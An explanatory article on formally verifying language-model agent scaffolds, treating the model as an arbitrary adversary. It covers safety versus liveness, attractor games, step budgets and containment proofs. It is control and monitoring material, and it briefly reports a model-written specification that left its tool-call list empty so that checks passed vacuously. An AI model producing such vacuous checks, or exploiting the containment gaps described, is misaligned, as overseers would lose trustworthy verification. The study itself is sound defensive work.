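# Termination and task completion when a language model is treated as an adversary

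## Agent loops, arbitrary outputs and two kinds of guarantee

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, carries out the actions requested in the model's replies, feeds the results back, and repeats. Coding agents, for example, read a repository, edit files and run tests. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule in every possible execution. It is hard to apply to agents because nobody has a specification from which to derive what a large language model will output. One approach is to treat the model as an adversary that may output anything, and to prove what the surrounding program guarantees regardless. This works well for prohibitions, such as "the agent reads no file outside its workspace". It cannot guarantee that the agent will complete its task, since an adversary may never help. Computer scientists have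 several ways to recover part of that guarantee, each with its own assumptions.

### The loop

The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that builds the prompt, parses the reply, runs tools and decides when to stop. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. In seven of them, the main structure is a cycle of thought, tool call and observation that ends when the model signals completion or a budget runs out.

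In each turn of such a cycle, the agent prompts the model, parses the reply, acts on it and observes the result. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small coding agent built for teaching and research, whose whole loop fits into 18 lines of Python. On each turn, Ark sends the model the task, its standing instructions and a record of recent steps. The model must answer in a fixed format that names one action and its input. If the reply breaks the format, Ark asks once for a corrected version and exits with an error if that also breaks it. Once it has a valid reply, Ark runs the requested tool (listing files, reading one, searching or running the tests) and stores the output for the next prompt. The "finish" action instead submits a patch, a text that lists the lines to change. The loop ends when Ark accepts a patch, or with an error when it reaches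 a maximum number of iterations.

A simpler agent might only repair a bug. Its scaffold sends the model the bug report and a log of earlier attempts. If the reply contains no readable patch, the scaffold notes this in the log and calls the model again. Otherwise, it applies the patch to a scratch copy of the code and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it merges the patch into the real code and stops. If not, it adds the failure messages to the log and calls the model again. Each reply is therefore a good patch, a bad patch or malformed text, and the number of rounds is unlimited. Aider, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, has nearly the same inner loop: it runs a linter and the tests after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, but only up to a set number of times.

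Here, a "good" patch is one that passes the tests, though such a patch can still be wrong. On one of the ten tasks that Valente gave Ark, the patch passed every test the agent could see but raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no identifier. For now, passing the tests will count as completing the task.

### A model that may return anything

To check a program automatically one needs a closed system, as the lecture slides of Brown University's *Automating safety property verification, intro to liveness* explain: the program together with some model of its environment. For an air conditioner the environment is the room temperature and a person pressing buttons. For an agent it is mostly the language model, and the most permissive description of a language model is a procedure that returns any value of the right type. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier,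 that takes a declaration and no more:

```
datatype Output = GoodPatch | BadPatch | Malformed

method {:extern} AskModel(log: seq<string>) returns (o: Output)
```

The method has no body and guarantees nothing about its result. The verifier can therefore assume only that `o` is one of three values, and it accepts a proof about the scaffold only if the proof holds for all three at every call. (The labels "good" and "bad" are a convenience of the formal model. The real scaffold has to run the tests to find out which kind of reply it has.) Verification researchers call this treatment of a result "havoc", after a statement in such languages that sets a variable to an arbitrary value. *Statements*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, gives the form `a := *`. The arbitrary model, in this sense, is the language model when the verifier assumes nothing about which output it returns.

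Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied the idea to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They proved that it permits file reads only inside the workspace, calls only to approved tools, and further steps only until a loop bound runs out. The method is attractive because the proof assumes nothing about how the model was trained, how capable it is, or whether it is trying to cause harm. Moon and Varshney compare it to a reactor whose control rods fall by gravity when active control is lost. Because the proof covers every sequence of outputs the model could produce, it still holds when sampling is random, when a hostile web page hijacks the model, or when a new version replaces it behind the same interface.

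The guarantee rests on premises about the software. Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the typed interface, and the parser must turn raw text into values of the declared type, so "anything" means any value of that type. The proof is strong when the agent has a few narrow actions, but Moon and Varshney concede that if one of the actions is "run this shell command", the guarantee shrinks to whatever can be guaranteed about the shell. The definition also assumes that the call returns; a hung connection is a separate fault that needs a timeout.

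*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a close variant of the arbitrary model. It adds an agent call to a typed programming language and models the language model as an arbitrary computable function. The call's result type includes "no result" because the agent may fail to produce one. The paper deliberately leaves out the language model's nondeterminism, so the function always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The arbitrary model defined above may answer the same prompt differently each time, which matters when a scaffold retries.

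### Three claims about the repair agent

Somebody responsible for the repair agent might want to prove any of three things about it.

- The merge rule: the scaffold never merges a patch that has not passed the tests.
- Termination: the scaffold reaches some final state, an error state included.
- Success: the scaffold reaches the final state in which the task has been done, which here means that it has merged a passing patch.

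As described, the repair agent can exit only by merging, so it terminates exactly when it succeeds. If it could also exit with an error after the tenth failed attempt, it could terminate without succeeding. Specifications of agents do not always make this difference clear. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 properties that a multi-agent system ought to have, one of which requires every sub-task to eventually end as completed, as an error or as canceled. This property requires termination but not success, since a system that canceled every sub-task on arrival would satisfy it.

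A repair agent can satisfy the merge rule just as easily, by never merging anything. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a tutorial on specifying algorithms, makes the same point about mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of code at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters the section satisfies that rule trivially.

### What a finite log can refute

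The merge rule is a safety property and success is a liveness property, and the distinction between the two classes is exact. Leslie Lamport described both classes in a 1977 paper on proving multiprocess programs correct, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness.

A run is one complete execution of the scaffold and model, finite or infinite. Formally, it is a sequence of states, each recording the log, the current patch, the latest test result and whether a merge has happened. Alpern and Schneider repeat the last state of a finished run forever, so the definitions only have to cover infinite runs. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. If the model is arbitrary, the runs include one for every possible sequence of replies.

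Write σ for an infinite sequence, σᵢ for its first i states, and αβ for a finite sequence α followed by an infinite one β. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterward. A liveness property is one that no finite sequence of events can rule out. Suppose the repair agent's log shows a malformed reply, then a bad patch, then a merge without a test run. This violates the merge rule, and Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, shows that the step at fault is the last one in the shortest prefix that violates the property. Now suppose the log shows only forty failed attempts. This refutes neither termination nor success, because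 the forty-first reply could be a good patch. Only a whole infinite run could refute either property.

The continuation β may be any sequence of states, including one the program could never produce. Anyone who knows an agent's code can infer that it will not merge anything after exiting with an error. "A merge eventually happens" is still a liveness property, because the classification depends only on the property, not on the program.

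Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The agent merges a passing patch within ten calls" is a safety property because ten calls without a merge violate it. Lamport notes that even the claim that something happens in less than a billion years is a safety property. This is why PocketFlow's loop bound is a safety property, like its workspace rule, and why step budgets are useful.

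Safety and liveness properties call for different proofs, as Alpern and Schneider note. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the merge rule, the invariant is "if there has been a merge, the merged patch had passed the tests". It holds at the start because nothing has been merged. A malformed reply or a patch that fails the tests leads to no merge, and the scaffold merges a good patch only after it has passed the tests. These cases cover every possible reply, so the merge rule holds for every model. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that each step reduces and that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of items left to process. The repair agent's loop has no such quantity, because a malformed reply brings the agent no nearer to a merge.

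### Splitting a property in two

Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the agent merges a patch, and never merges an untested one". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, and their construction shows how to find the two.

Any property P is the conjunction of a safety property C and a liveness property L. C is the closure of P, the smallest safety property that contains P. *Proving Possibility Properties* (2016) defines it as the set of all runs whose every finite prefix can be extended to a run in P. L consists of every run that is in P or outside C. Both C and L contain P, and any run in both must be in P, so their conjunction is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If none is, α cannot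 be extended to a run in P, so every continuation of α is outside C and hence in L.

For the repair agent, C is the set of runs with no untested merge, because any log without an untested merge could still continue to a tested one. L contains the runs that satisfy the full requirement and the runs with an untested merge, which together are the runs in which some merge happens. So the theorem splits the requirement into the merge rule and "a merge eventually happens". The more familiar case is total correctness, the textbook standard for ordinary programs, which Alpern and Schneider split into partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right), which is safety, and termination, which is liveness.

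The theorem applies to every property, so a requirement that an agent complete its task has a liveness part unless it is a pure safety property, as it is when the task has a deadline. The theorem does not help prove the liveness part.

### Always, eventually, infinitely often

Temporal logic gives these claims a compact notation. In its linear form, a formula is true or false of a single run:

- G p, "always p": p holds in every state of the run.
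- F p, "eventually p": p holds in at least one state.
- GF p, "infinitely often p": after every point in the run, however late, there is still a state to come in which p holds.

Lamport writes □ and ◇ for G and F. If every reply is malformed, the repair agent's run satisfies GF *asked*, where *asked* is true in the states in which the scaffold calls the model. A run that ends in a merge does not satisfy it, because its final state, which contains no call, repeats forever.

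The branching form describes all the runs that can start from a state. A means "on every run from here" and E means "on at least one run from here". AG p means that p holds in every state the system can reach, AF p means that every run eventually reaches a state where p holds, and EF p means that at least one run does. When the model is arbitrary, A covers every reply the model might give, while E requires only that some replies would satisfy the property.

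The three claims are as follows, where *merged* means the scaffold has merged the current patch, *passed* means the current patch has passed the tests, and *stopped* means the scaffold has reached a final state.

| Claim | Of one run | Of the agent with any model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rule | G(*merged* → *passed*) | AG(*merged* → *passed*) | safety |
| Termination | F *stopped* | AF *stopped* | liveness |
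| Success | F(*merged* ∧ *passed*) | AF(*merged* ∧ *passed*) | liveness |

EF *merged* is not in the table because it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. It can't be tested run by run, since a single run that reaches a merge makes it true for the whole system. It is also much weaker than success. Allegrini and colleagues include both kinds. One of their liveness properties, AG(*request* → AF *response*), requires that every user request eventually receive a response. One of their reachability properties is EF *response*, which they describe as meaning that it is always possible to reach a state in which the system replies to the user. Evaluated at the start of a run, EF *response* means only that a reply is possible from there. "Always possible" would be AG EF *response*, which means that some continuation leads to a reply from every state the system can reach. The repair agent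 satisfies AG EF *merged* even with a model that will in fact return malformed text forever, because at any point before the merge a good patch on the next call would lead to one.

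## Why an arbitrary model can always block success

At every point before a merge, the repair agent could succeed on its next call, but nobody can prove that it will. A stronger verifier would not help, because the claim that it will succeed is false when the model is arbitrary, and one counterexample is enough to show this.

### The blocking argument

The declaration of `AskModel` allows any of the three outputs at any call, so it permits a model that always returns `Malformed`, whatever the log contains. With this model, the scaffold starts with nothing merged, and after each reply it adds a note to the log, merges nothing and calls the model again. By induction, no number of replies leads to a merge. The run is infinite and F(*merged* ∧ *passed*) is false of it. Success requires that formula to hold on every run, so the agent does not have the success property.

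The argument carries over to any scaffold and any goal that needs a useful output, meaning that the scaffold never reaches the goal when every reply is malformed. No scaffold can reach such a goal with every model, because one possible model always returns malformed text. This is close to a tautology, so no amount of engineering gets around it. Clearer prompts, fuller error messages and more retries may well change what a real language model returns, but an arbitrary model can still return malformed text every time.

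A narrower output type only moves the problem. If the scaffold could force every reply to parse, `Malformed` could be dropped from the type, but a model that always returns `BadPatch` would still block the merge. Removing `BadPatch` as well would make success provable, but the code that turns raw text into typed values would then have to ensure that every patch passes the tests. It could do so only by running the tests and asking the model again after each failure, which is the original loop. Adding the postcondition `ensures o == GoodPatch` to `AskModel` has the same effect, and Dafny accepts it without proof because the method has no body to check it against.

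A model can block success without being hostile. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) tests a control layer that certifies the evidence an agent submits before letting it act. In the first fixed test run, the layer met every safety criterion, allowing no unsafe actions and deferring all six cases it was required to defer. It failed the liveness criterion because only two of the four cases that called for action went through. The model had submitted both positive proofs but left out one of the two refutations required for each scenario. In an exploratory rerun, all four cases went through. Safety held in both runs, but completion depended on which evidence the model submitted.

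### The same argument as a game

It is easy to guess a bad model for a loop this small. For a larger scaffold, we can compute the answer by treating the run as a game on a graph. The nodes are the states of the system and the edges are the possible steps. Each state belongs to one of two players, who chooses the next edge when play arrives there. In a reachability game, the first player wins if play reaches a target state. Here the first player makes the scaffold's moves and the second picks the model's replies.

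The repair agent's log grows without limit, but it does not affect the scaffold's next move, and the arbitrary model can give any reply regardless of what the log contains. Leaving the log out gives a game with six states.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| asking | model | malformed, testing a bad patch, testing a good patch |
| malformed | scaffold | asking |
| testing a bad patch | scaffold | asking |
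| testing a good patch | scaffold | passed |
| passed | scaffold | merged |
| merged | scaffold | merged |

The states from which the scaffold's player can force play into the target form a set called the attractor. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) builds it in layers. The first layer, A₀, is the target itself. Each later layer Aⱼ₊₁ contains everything in Aⱼ and adds:

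- every scaffold state with at least one edge into Aⱼ;
- every model state whose edges all lead into Aⱼ.

The attractor is the union of the layers. The adversarial assumption lies entirely in the difference between "at least one" and "all".

With *merged* as the target, A₀ contains only *merged*. A₁ adds *passed*, whose only edge leads to *merged*, and A₂ adds *testing a good patch*. A₃ adds nothing. *Malformed* and *testing a bad patch* each have a single edge, to *asking*, which is not in A₂. The model chooses the move from *asking*, and two of the three edges lead outside A₂. Since A₃ equals A₂, no later layer can add anything. The scaffold can therefore force a merge only after it has a good patch.

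The three remaining states form a trap. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) shows that, outside the attractor, no scaffold state has an edge into it and every model state has at least one edge that stays out. The model's player can therefore avoid the target forever by always taking such an edge. In the repair agent, this edge runs from *asking* to *malformed*, as in the blocking argument. The strategy requires no memory or understanding of the scaffold, so a broken server that returned empty strings would block success as reliably as a skilled adversary.

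The game view is more useful when the scaffold has choices of its own. Suppose it could pick one of ten prompts, or one of five language models, before each call. Every choice leads to another asking state with an edge to a malformed reply, so the attractor does not grow, and no policy for choosing guarantees a merge. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that reachability games on finite graphs are determined, meaning that from every state one player or the other has a winning strategy. Since the scaffold has none here, a single strategy for replying defeats all its policies. The attractor would grow if the scaffold could reach the goal from a malformed reply without calling the model, as a fallback allows.

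*Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) reports that computing an attractor takes time linear in the number of edges. Anyone who can draw a scaffold as a finite state diagram can therefore check mechanically whether it guarantees success with every model.

### When "eventually" means "within N steps"

If the repair agent exits with an error after its second failed attempt, it terminates with every model, but a model can still prevent a merge. When *merged* and *error* are both targets, every reply to the second call leads to a target, so the second asking state enters the attractor at layer three and the first at layer five. Neither asking state enters the attractor if *merged* is the only target.

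From a state that first appears in layer j, the scaffold can reach the target in at most j steps. The longest run from the first asking state does take five steps: a malformed reply, a second call, a good patch, a passing test, and a merge. More generally, if each step has finitely many possible outcomes, a scaffold that stops on every possible run stops within some fixed number of steps.

A language model call has finitely many possible replies if the reply has a maximum length. The model builds each reply from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a cap of L tokens allows 1 + V + V² + … + Vᴸ possible replies. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a cap of 1,000, that is about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, but the argument works for any finite number. The rest of the system, including test results and tool outputs, must also have finitely many possible outcomes at each step.

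The proof arranges all the runs in a tree. The root is the initial state, the children of each node are the states that can come next, and each branch ends at its first final state. Suppose every run reaches a final state but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. Then the tree has arbitrarily long branches, so it has infinitely many nodes. Each node has finitely many children, so at least one child of the root has infinitely many nodes below it, as does one of that child's children, and so on. Following these nodes downward gives an infinite branch (König's lemma). This branch is a run that never reaches a final state, which contradicts the assumption. So some N is enough for all runs. *Weighted Programming* (2022) proves the same equivalence for a small programming language, where a program terminates on every run from a given starting state exactly when one bound covers the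 length of all its computation paths.

"The system reaches a final state within N steps" is a safety property, as is any claim with a fixed deadline. If a finitely branching system terminates for an arbitrary model, such an N exists, so a proof of termination also proves a safety property, even if it never mentions N. This is the precise sense in which only safety properties can be guaranteed for an arbitrary model. Some claims that the scaffold eventually reaches a state still hold, but only because the scaffold reaches that state within a bounded number of steps. For example, we can prove that a scaffold that limits its attempts gives every request some reply, perhaps an error, but not that it gives every request a correct answer, because the model may return only malformed text.

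More generally, an arbitrary model places no condition on a run as a whole. A sequence of states is a run if it begins in an initial state and the scaffold and model can take each step. Any sequence that isn't a run fails at an identifiable step, so the set of all runs is a safety property, and every provable fact about the agent follows from it. To prove success, one has to rule out some infinite sequences, or treat them as negligible, even though every step in them is allowed. Progress assumptions are different ways of doing this.

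Without the condition on branching, every run can stop even though no N bounds the length of all runs. Suppose the model may return a plan of any length, and the scaffold carries out the items one by one without calling the model again. Every run stops, but a longer plan is always possible, so there is no such N. In the game, the asking state has successors in later and later layers, and no single layer contains them all. The layer-by-layer calculation therefore never adds the asking state, although the scaffold wins from there.

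*Bounded Termination of Monotonicity-Constraint Transition Systems* (2012) gives an example of the same effect, an abstract version of the Ackermann function. The abstract program always terminates, but from the starting state (2, 1) it can run for N + 1 steps for any N, because a single step may set a variable to any of infinitely many values. Formal models of agents can easily have the same property. For example, a Dafny model that gives the reply the type `string` allows infinitely many replies, even if the real service cuts them off at a few thousand tokens.

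### What containment verification proves

The safety half of the slogan has a worked example in Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow. Their theorem concerns two state machines that accept the same actions from the model. One is an abstract specification of safe behaviour and the other is a detailed description of the scaffold. In each step, the machine is in a state s, the model issues an action a, the machine emits an event e (such as a file read) and moves to a state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether the step is acceptable. The theorem has two premises:

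- The abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions.
- The detailed machine refines the abstract one. The two machines start in matching states, and whenever the detailed machine takes a step from a matching state, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the detailed step must obey the detailed one.

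If both premises hold, the detailed machine obeys its policy with every model. To prove this, Moon and Varshney take any run of the detailed machine and build the matching abstract run step by step, using the same actions. The first premise makes every abstract step acceptable, and the second extends this to the detailed machine. The proof uses only the model's sequence of actions, so the result also covers random sampling.

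For PocketFlow, the final lemma applies this result to the three rules on file reads, tool calls and steps. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, in four pipeline runs on two example agents. Dafny checked each path through the agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The demonstration covers a very small framework whose interface has four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney leave frameworks with dozens of actions to future work.

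The proof removes the model from the list of things one has to trust. Besides the premises about the typed interface and the parser, the list still includes:

- the policy itself, which may fail to capture what its author meant;
- the definitions that match the two machines' states and events;

- Dafny's verifier and its compiler, which translates the proved code into Python;
- the small piece of code that hands the model's actions to the verified loop.

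The theorem covers the detailed state machine, but no formal proof connects that machine to the running Python program where concurrency, timing or hardware faults matter. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and the program recorded only permitted events.

Some safety questions about agents have no computable answer. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, treat an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general-purpose computer. They show that, given a dangerous program, no algorithm can predict whether the agent will run some program equivalent to it. The problem becomes decidable if context, values and running time have limits, but it is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.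 This is compatible with the fast attractor calculation, which takes time linear in the size of the state diagram, because a program with n bits of memory can have a diagram with 2ⁿ states.

Moon and Varshney avoid the difficulty by choosing rules about the form of an action, such as the path in a read request, which a scaffold can check directly. Franco and Gershenson's results apply to rules about what an arbitrary program would do if run. They also apply to combinations of agents, since Franco and Gershenson show that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

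*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification, verification and enforcement methods, recommends claiming only that a stochastic agent breaks the policy with probability less than some ε. That is a sensible fallback for rules that no gate can check. Where the scaffold can check every action, it can guarantee that the agent never breaks the policy. This guarantee is stronger because it does not depend on how the model tends to behave.

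### A scaffold that does nothing

A scaffold that never acts satisfies all three PocketFlow rules, just as a repair agent that never merges satisfies the merge rule. In Moon and Varshney's model, a rejected action becomes a step with no effect, so a scaffold that rejected every action would also comply.

Even the limit on steps does not guarantee termination by itself. It only keeps a counter below a maximum, and a loop could still run forever without raising the counter. Proving termination also requires showing that every turn raises the counter, including turns in which the scaffold rejects the action, and that the loop exits at the maximum.

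Empty compliance occurred in Moon and Varshney's experiments. Their second example agent fetches documents from an approved list and records them in a dedicated field. The specification template had no such field, only fields for file reads and tool calls. When the language model that wrote the specification had access to the agent's code, it left the template's list of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true of every reachable state, without restricting which documents the agent fetched. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks, including one for vacuous specifications.

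Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. In temporal logic, this is an EF claim. For the repair agent, the corresponding check is EF *merged*, which fails if the scaffold makes merging impossible, for example because its parser rejects every patch. Passing the check does not guarantee that a model will get a patch merged.

Inactivity can also make a defective rule look safe, so a clean safety record with a passive model is weak evidence that the rules are right. In one control test, *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* gave the layer a deliberately unsound rule, which violates the assumptions of its safety theorems. Both Claude agents left the rule out of their submissions, so no bad action resulted. The GPT agents and a small Qwen model applied it as instructed, and the layer admitted an action that it should have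 refused. The paper also tests using ordinary code to fill in proofs that the model leaves out. This makes completion on a single attempt more likely, but the code also applies defective rules that a passive model would have skipped.

### Published promises that something will happen

Several specifications for agents include liveness claims. A quick test of each, based on the blocking argument, is to check whether the promised event would still happen if every model reply were malformed text.

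Allegrini and colleagues describe a host agent that takes a user's request, works out what the user wants, and has a language model plan the work as a graph of sub-tasks, some of which depend on others. The host sends each sub-task to another agent or a tool, collects the results and replies to the user. Allegrini and colleagues list sixteen properties of the host, HP1 to HP16, nine of which concern progress or the possibility of a reply.

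| Property | Requirement | With an arbitrary model |
|---|---|---|
| HP1 | every request eventually gets a response | can hold if an error message counts as a response |
| HP2 | the host eventually clarifies the user's intent | needs a useful reply from the model, and perhaps from the user |
| HP3 | once the intent is clear, the model eventually builds a plan | needs a useful reply |
| HP4 | the host eventually invokes every sub-task in the plan | needs earlier sub-tasks to succeed |
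| HP5 | every invoked sub-task eventually produces a result | can hold if a timeout error counts as a result |
| HP6 | once all results are in, the host eventually combines them | can hold if ordinary code does the combining |
| HP13 | every call to another agent eventually gets a response | can hold if the scaffold enforces a timeout |
| HP14 | every call to a tool server eventually gets a response | can hold if the scaffold enforces a timeout |
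| HP15 | a state in which the host replies is reachable | holds if one possible run contains a reply |

HP3 fails in the same way as the repair agent's success claim, because an arbitrary model might never return a readable plan. A scaffold could satisfy HP2 by recording "unknown" as the user's intent, but that would hardly count as clarifying it. HP12 requires only that each request lead to either a plan or a clarification step, so a scaffold can satisfy it by itself if asking the user to rephrase counts as clarification.

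HP4 can be false because of another of the host's rules, HP10, which forbids invoking a sub-task until every sub-task it depends on has completed. Suppose a plan has two sub-tasks, the second depends on the first, and the first ends in a permanent error after all its retries. The host can then never invoke the second, so HP4 is false.

The same failure undermines HP1, because HP11 lets the host respond only after it has invoked every sub-task in the plan. As written, HP11 blocks even an error message. The host could discard the plan and make another, but each new plan would also come from the model and could fail in the same way. Restricting HP11 to responses that report success would remove the conflict and leave HP1 provable.

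Allegrini and colleagues list HP13 and HP14 under fairness, which they describe as an assumption that outside calls end either in a result or in a failure such as a timeout. A scaffold with its own clock can guarantee this, since it can give up on a call without the other side's cooperation. They write in HP14 that calls to tool servers "eventually succeed", and then explain this as not remaining pending indefinitely. The formula requires only that calls do not remain pending, so a tool server that answers every call with an error satisfies it.

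HP15 is weak because it assumes the model cooperates. To check an EF claim, one gives every state in the game to the scaffold's player, who then also picks the model's replies and can choose the one that leads to the goal. The repair agent satisfies EF *merged* because the model could return a good patch on the first call. An EF claim is worth checking because it exposes scaffolds with no route to the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a user will get an answer.

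*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint without peer review, makes a more direct claim. It treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite state machine, and its library of 23 temporal-logic templates includes G(*request* → F *response*) for tool and skill calls. The paper calls this formula a liveness guarantee that prevents requests from hanging. With an arbitrary model, the formula can hold only if the scaffold or the server on the other end sends some response without waiting for a useful output, and the template does not supply a mechanism for that.

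AgentVerify's method of checking is also a poor match for the claim. Its more successful component examines recorded runs, which are finite. A log that ends with an unanswered request does not refute the formula, because the response could still come later. A log in which every request has a response does not show that the next request will get one, or that requests in other runs will. A checker can count an unanswered request at the end of a log as a violation, but it is then checking that responses came before the log ended, which is a safety property.

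A second template in the library requires a skill's result within 50 steps, so a monitor can detect a violation at step 50. The paper's live monitor works with deadlines of this kind. Its accuracy on 15 synthetic scenarios was 6.67%, against 86.67% for the analysis of complete logs. The paper attributes this to violations that span more steps than the deadlines allow for, and it calls an extension to liveness properties without deadlines an engineering challenge that would require more bookkeeping. More bookkeeping would not be enough, because no finite record violates such a property. Checking the state machine itself is feasible. The benchmark agent's state machine has about 120 states, and searching it for a cycle in which a request stays unanswered would show whether the claim holds for every reply that the machine allows.

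Other work explicitly limits its claims to safety. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, presents Agentic Redux, an architecture in which agents may only propose changes to a shared state. A central component commits a change if the change preserves a list of invariants, and logs its decision either way. Sterling proves that every reachable state satisfies the invariants for every sequence of model replies and every order of events. In one example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The central component can approve either purchase but never both. It could also reject every proposal and log its reasons, and the invariants would still hold.

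Sterling leaves liveness to a separate paper. In his system for disclosing security flaws, an agent publishes a cryptographic hash of a report as a commitment and reveals the report later. One invariant requires that each hash belong to exactly one report and that nobody resolve a commitment that does not exist or is already resolved. He defers the liveness requirement that every commitment eventually be resolved. Under the theorem he proves, an agent may therefore publish commitments and never reveal a report.

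## Step budgets, retry limits and timeouts

A step budget is a fixed maximum number of model calls or loop iterations, after which the scaffold stops. Because the scaffold keeps the count and the model cannot interfere with it, the budget guarantees termination with any model, provided that each call returns. It does not guarantee success, because the model may never give a useful reply.

### A counter the model cannot change

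The repair agent's loop had no quantity that every turn reduces. A step budget adds one:

```
datatype Result = Merged | Exhausted

method Repair(budget: nat) returns (r: Result)
{
  var log: seq<string> := [];
  var left := budget;
  while left > 0
    decreases left
  {
    left := left - 1;
    var o := AskModel(log);
    if o == GoodPatch { return Merged; }
    log := log + ["attempt failed"];
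  }
  return Exhausted;
}
```

The `decreases` clause names the quantity, which verification researchers call a ranking function. Here it is `left`, the number of turns remaining. `left` is a natural number that starts at `budget` and falls by one each turn, and the loop exits when it reaches zero, so the loop makes at most `budget` model calls. This bound holds for any reply `o`, because the model only receives the log and returns a value, and cannot write to `left`.

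As with PocketFlow's step limit, the proof requires every turn to change the counter, so Dafny would reject the loop if only bad patches lowered `left`. A limit on consecutive failures does not meet this condition. If the scaffold gives up after three malformed replies in a row but resets the count after every readable one, a model can alternate two malformed replies with a bad patch forever without reaching the limit.

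Dafny rejects the method for any budget if we add `ensures r == Merged`, because a model that always returns `Malformed` still prevents the merge.

### What an exhausted loop should return

A bounded loop needs a rule for the moment when the count reaches zero, and one tempting rule is wrong. Write fixₙ for a loop that may run its body n more times. A compact definition has two parts:

- if n is above zero, fixₙ runs the body once and gives it fixₙ₋₁ as the way to continue;
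- fix₀ returns its input unchanged.

This definition is convenient because the loop's output has the same type as its input, so programmers can chain loops freely. The loop also terminates. But when it runs out of attempts, its caller receives the last failed attempt in the same form as a successful one. If the repair agent's loop worked this way and the next component merged whatever patch came out, then after ten failed attempts the rule that ensures termination would cause a patch that had failed the tests to be merged, which breaks the merge rule.

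The Dafny method avoids this because `Exhausted` is a different value from `Merged`, and a caller has to handle both. A useful exhausted result would also record which limit was reached, the last test results, and the changes the agent had already made. The scaffold could use its final call to ask the model for its best answer so far, which may help a person who takes over the task. That answer has passed no check, so the scaffold should return it under a separate label.

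If the caller restarts the loop after every `Exhausted`, the system as a whole can still run forever, so the caller also needs a limit on restarts.

### Loops whose length the model chooses

In the earlier example, where the model may return a plan of any length, every run stops, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all runs. This follows from the ranking argument. Once the plan has arrived, the number of unfinished items is a valid ranking function. Before it arrives, no natural number is large enough to be the rank, because the model may return a longer plan.

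A proof of termination can instead use a pair of numbers: how many plans the scaffold may still request, and how many items are left in the current plan. Pairs are ordered by the first number, with ties broken by the second. Requesting a plan lowers the first number, so the pair decreases however many items the new plan has. Finishing an item lowers the second number and leaves the first unchanged. The first number can fall only finitely many times, and while it stays the same the second can fall only finitely many times, so every run ends.

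But the step from (1, 0) may lead to (0, 5) or to (0, 5,000,000), so no single limit covers all runs, and the proof gives no deadline or maximum bill. An explicit cap makes it possible to set both. For example, three plans of at most 50 items each allow at most three model calls and 150 tool runs. Capping reply length also gives a bound, but a loose one. If a reply can have 4,000 tokens and each item needs at least one, a plan can contain up to 4,000 items.

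If a scaffold lets the model extend its step budget only once, by any finite amount it asks for, every run will stop, but no single step limit holds for all runs. If the scaffold grants every request, a run may never stop.

The model can also write a loop inside a single tool call, such as a shell command that checks every five seconds whether a build has finished. The scaffold counts this as one step, so `left` does not change while the command runs. If the build has crashed, the command never ends, and the step budget cannot stop it.

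### Limits inside limits

An agent can often make more calls than the limit in its configuration file. Suppose an agent may take 20 steps. In each step, the scaffold allows five tries at getting a readable reply, and in each try, the network library makes up to three attempts to reach the model provider. In the worst case, the agent sends 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 requests.

To prove this, let s be the number of steps left after the current one, r the number of further tries left in this step, and t the number of further attempts left in this try. The ranking function 15s + 3r + t is the most requests that can still follow the current one. It starts at 15 × 19 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 299.

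- A further attempt lowers t by one.
- A further try lowers r by one and resets t to 2. The total falls by three and rises by at most two.
- A further step lowers s by one and resets r to 4 and t to 2. The total falls by 15 and rises by at most 14.

The total therefore falls with every request, and there are at most 300 requests. If "five retries" and "three retries" don't include the original attempt, the limit is 20 × 6 × 4 = 480. Ark, the small teaching agent described earlier, has a simpler form of this nesting. It can ask for one corrected reply per iteration, so a limit of N iterations allows up to 2N model calls.

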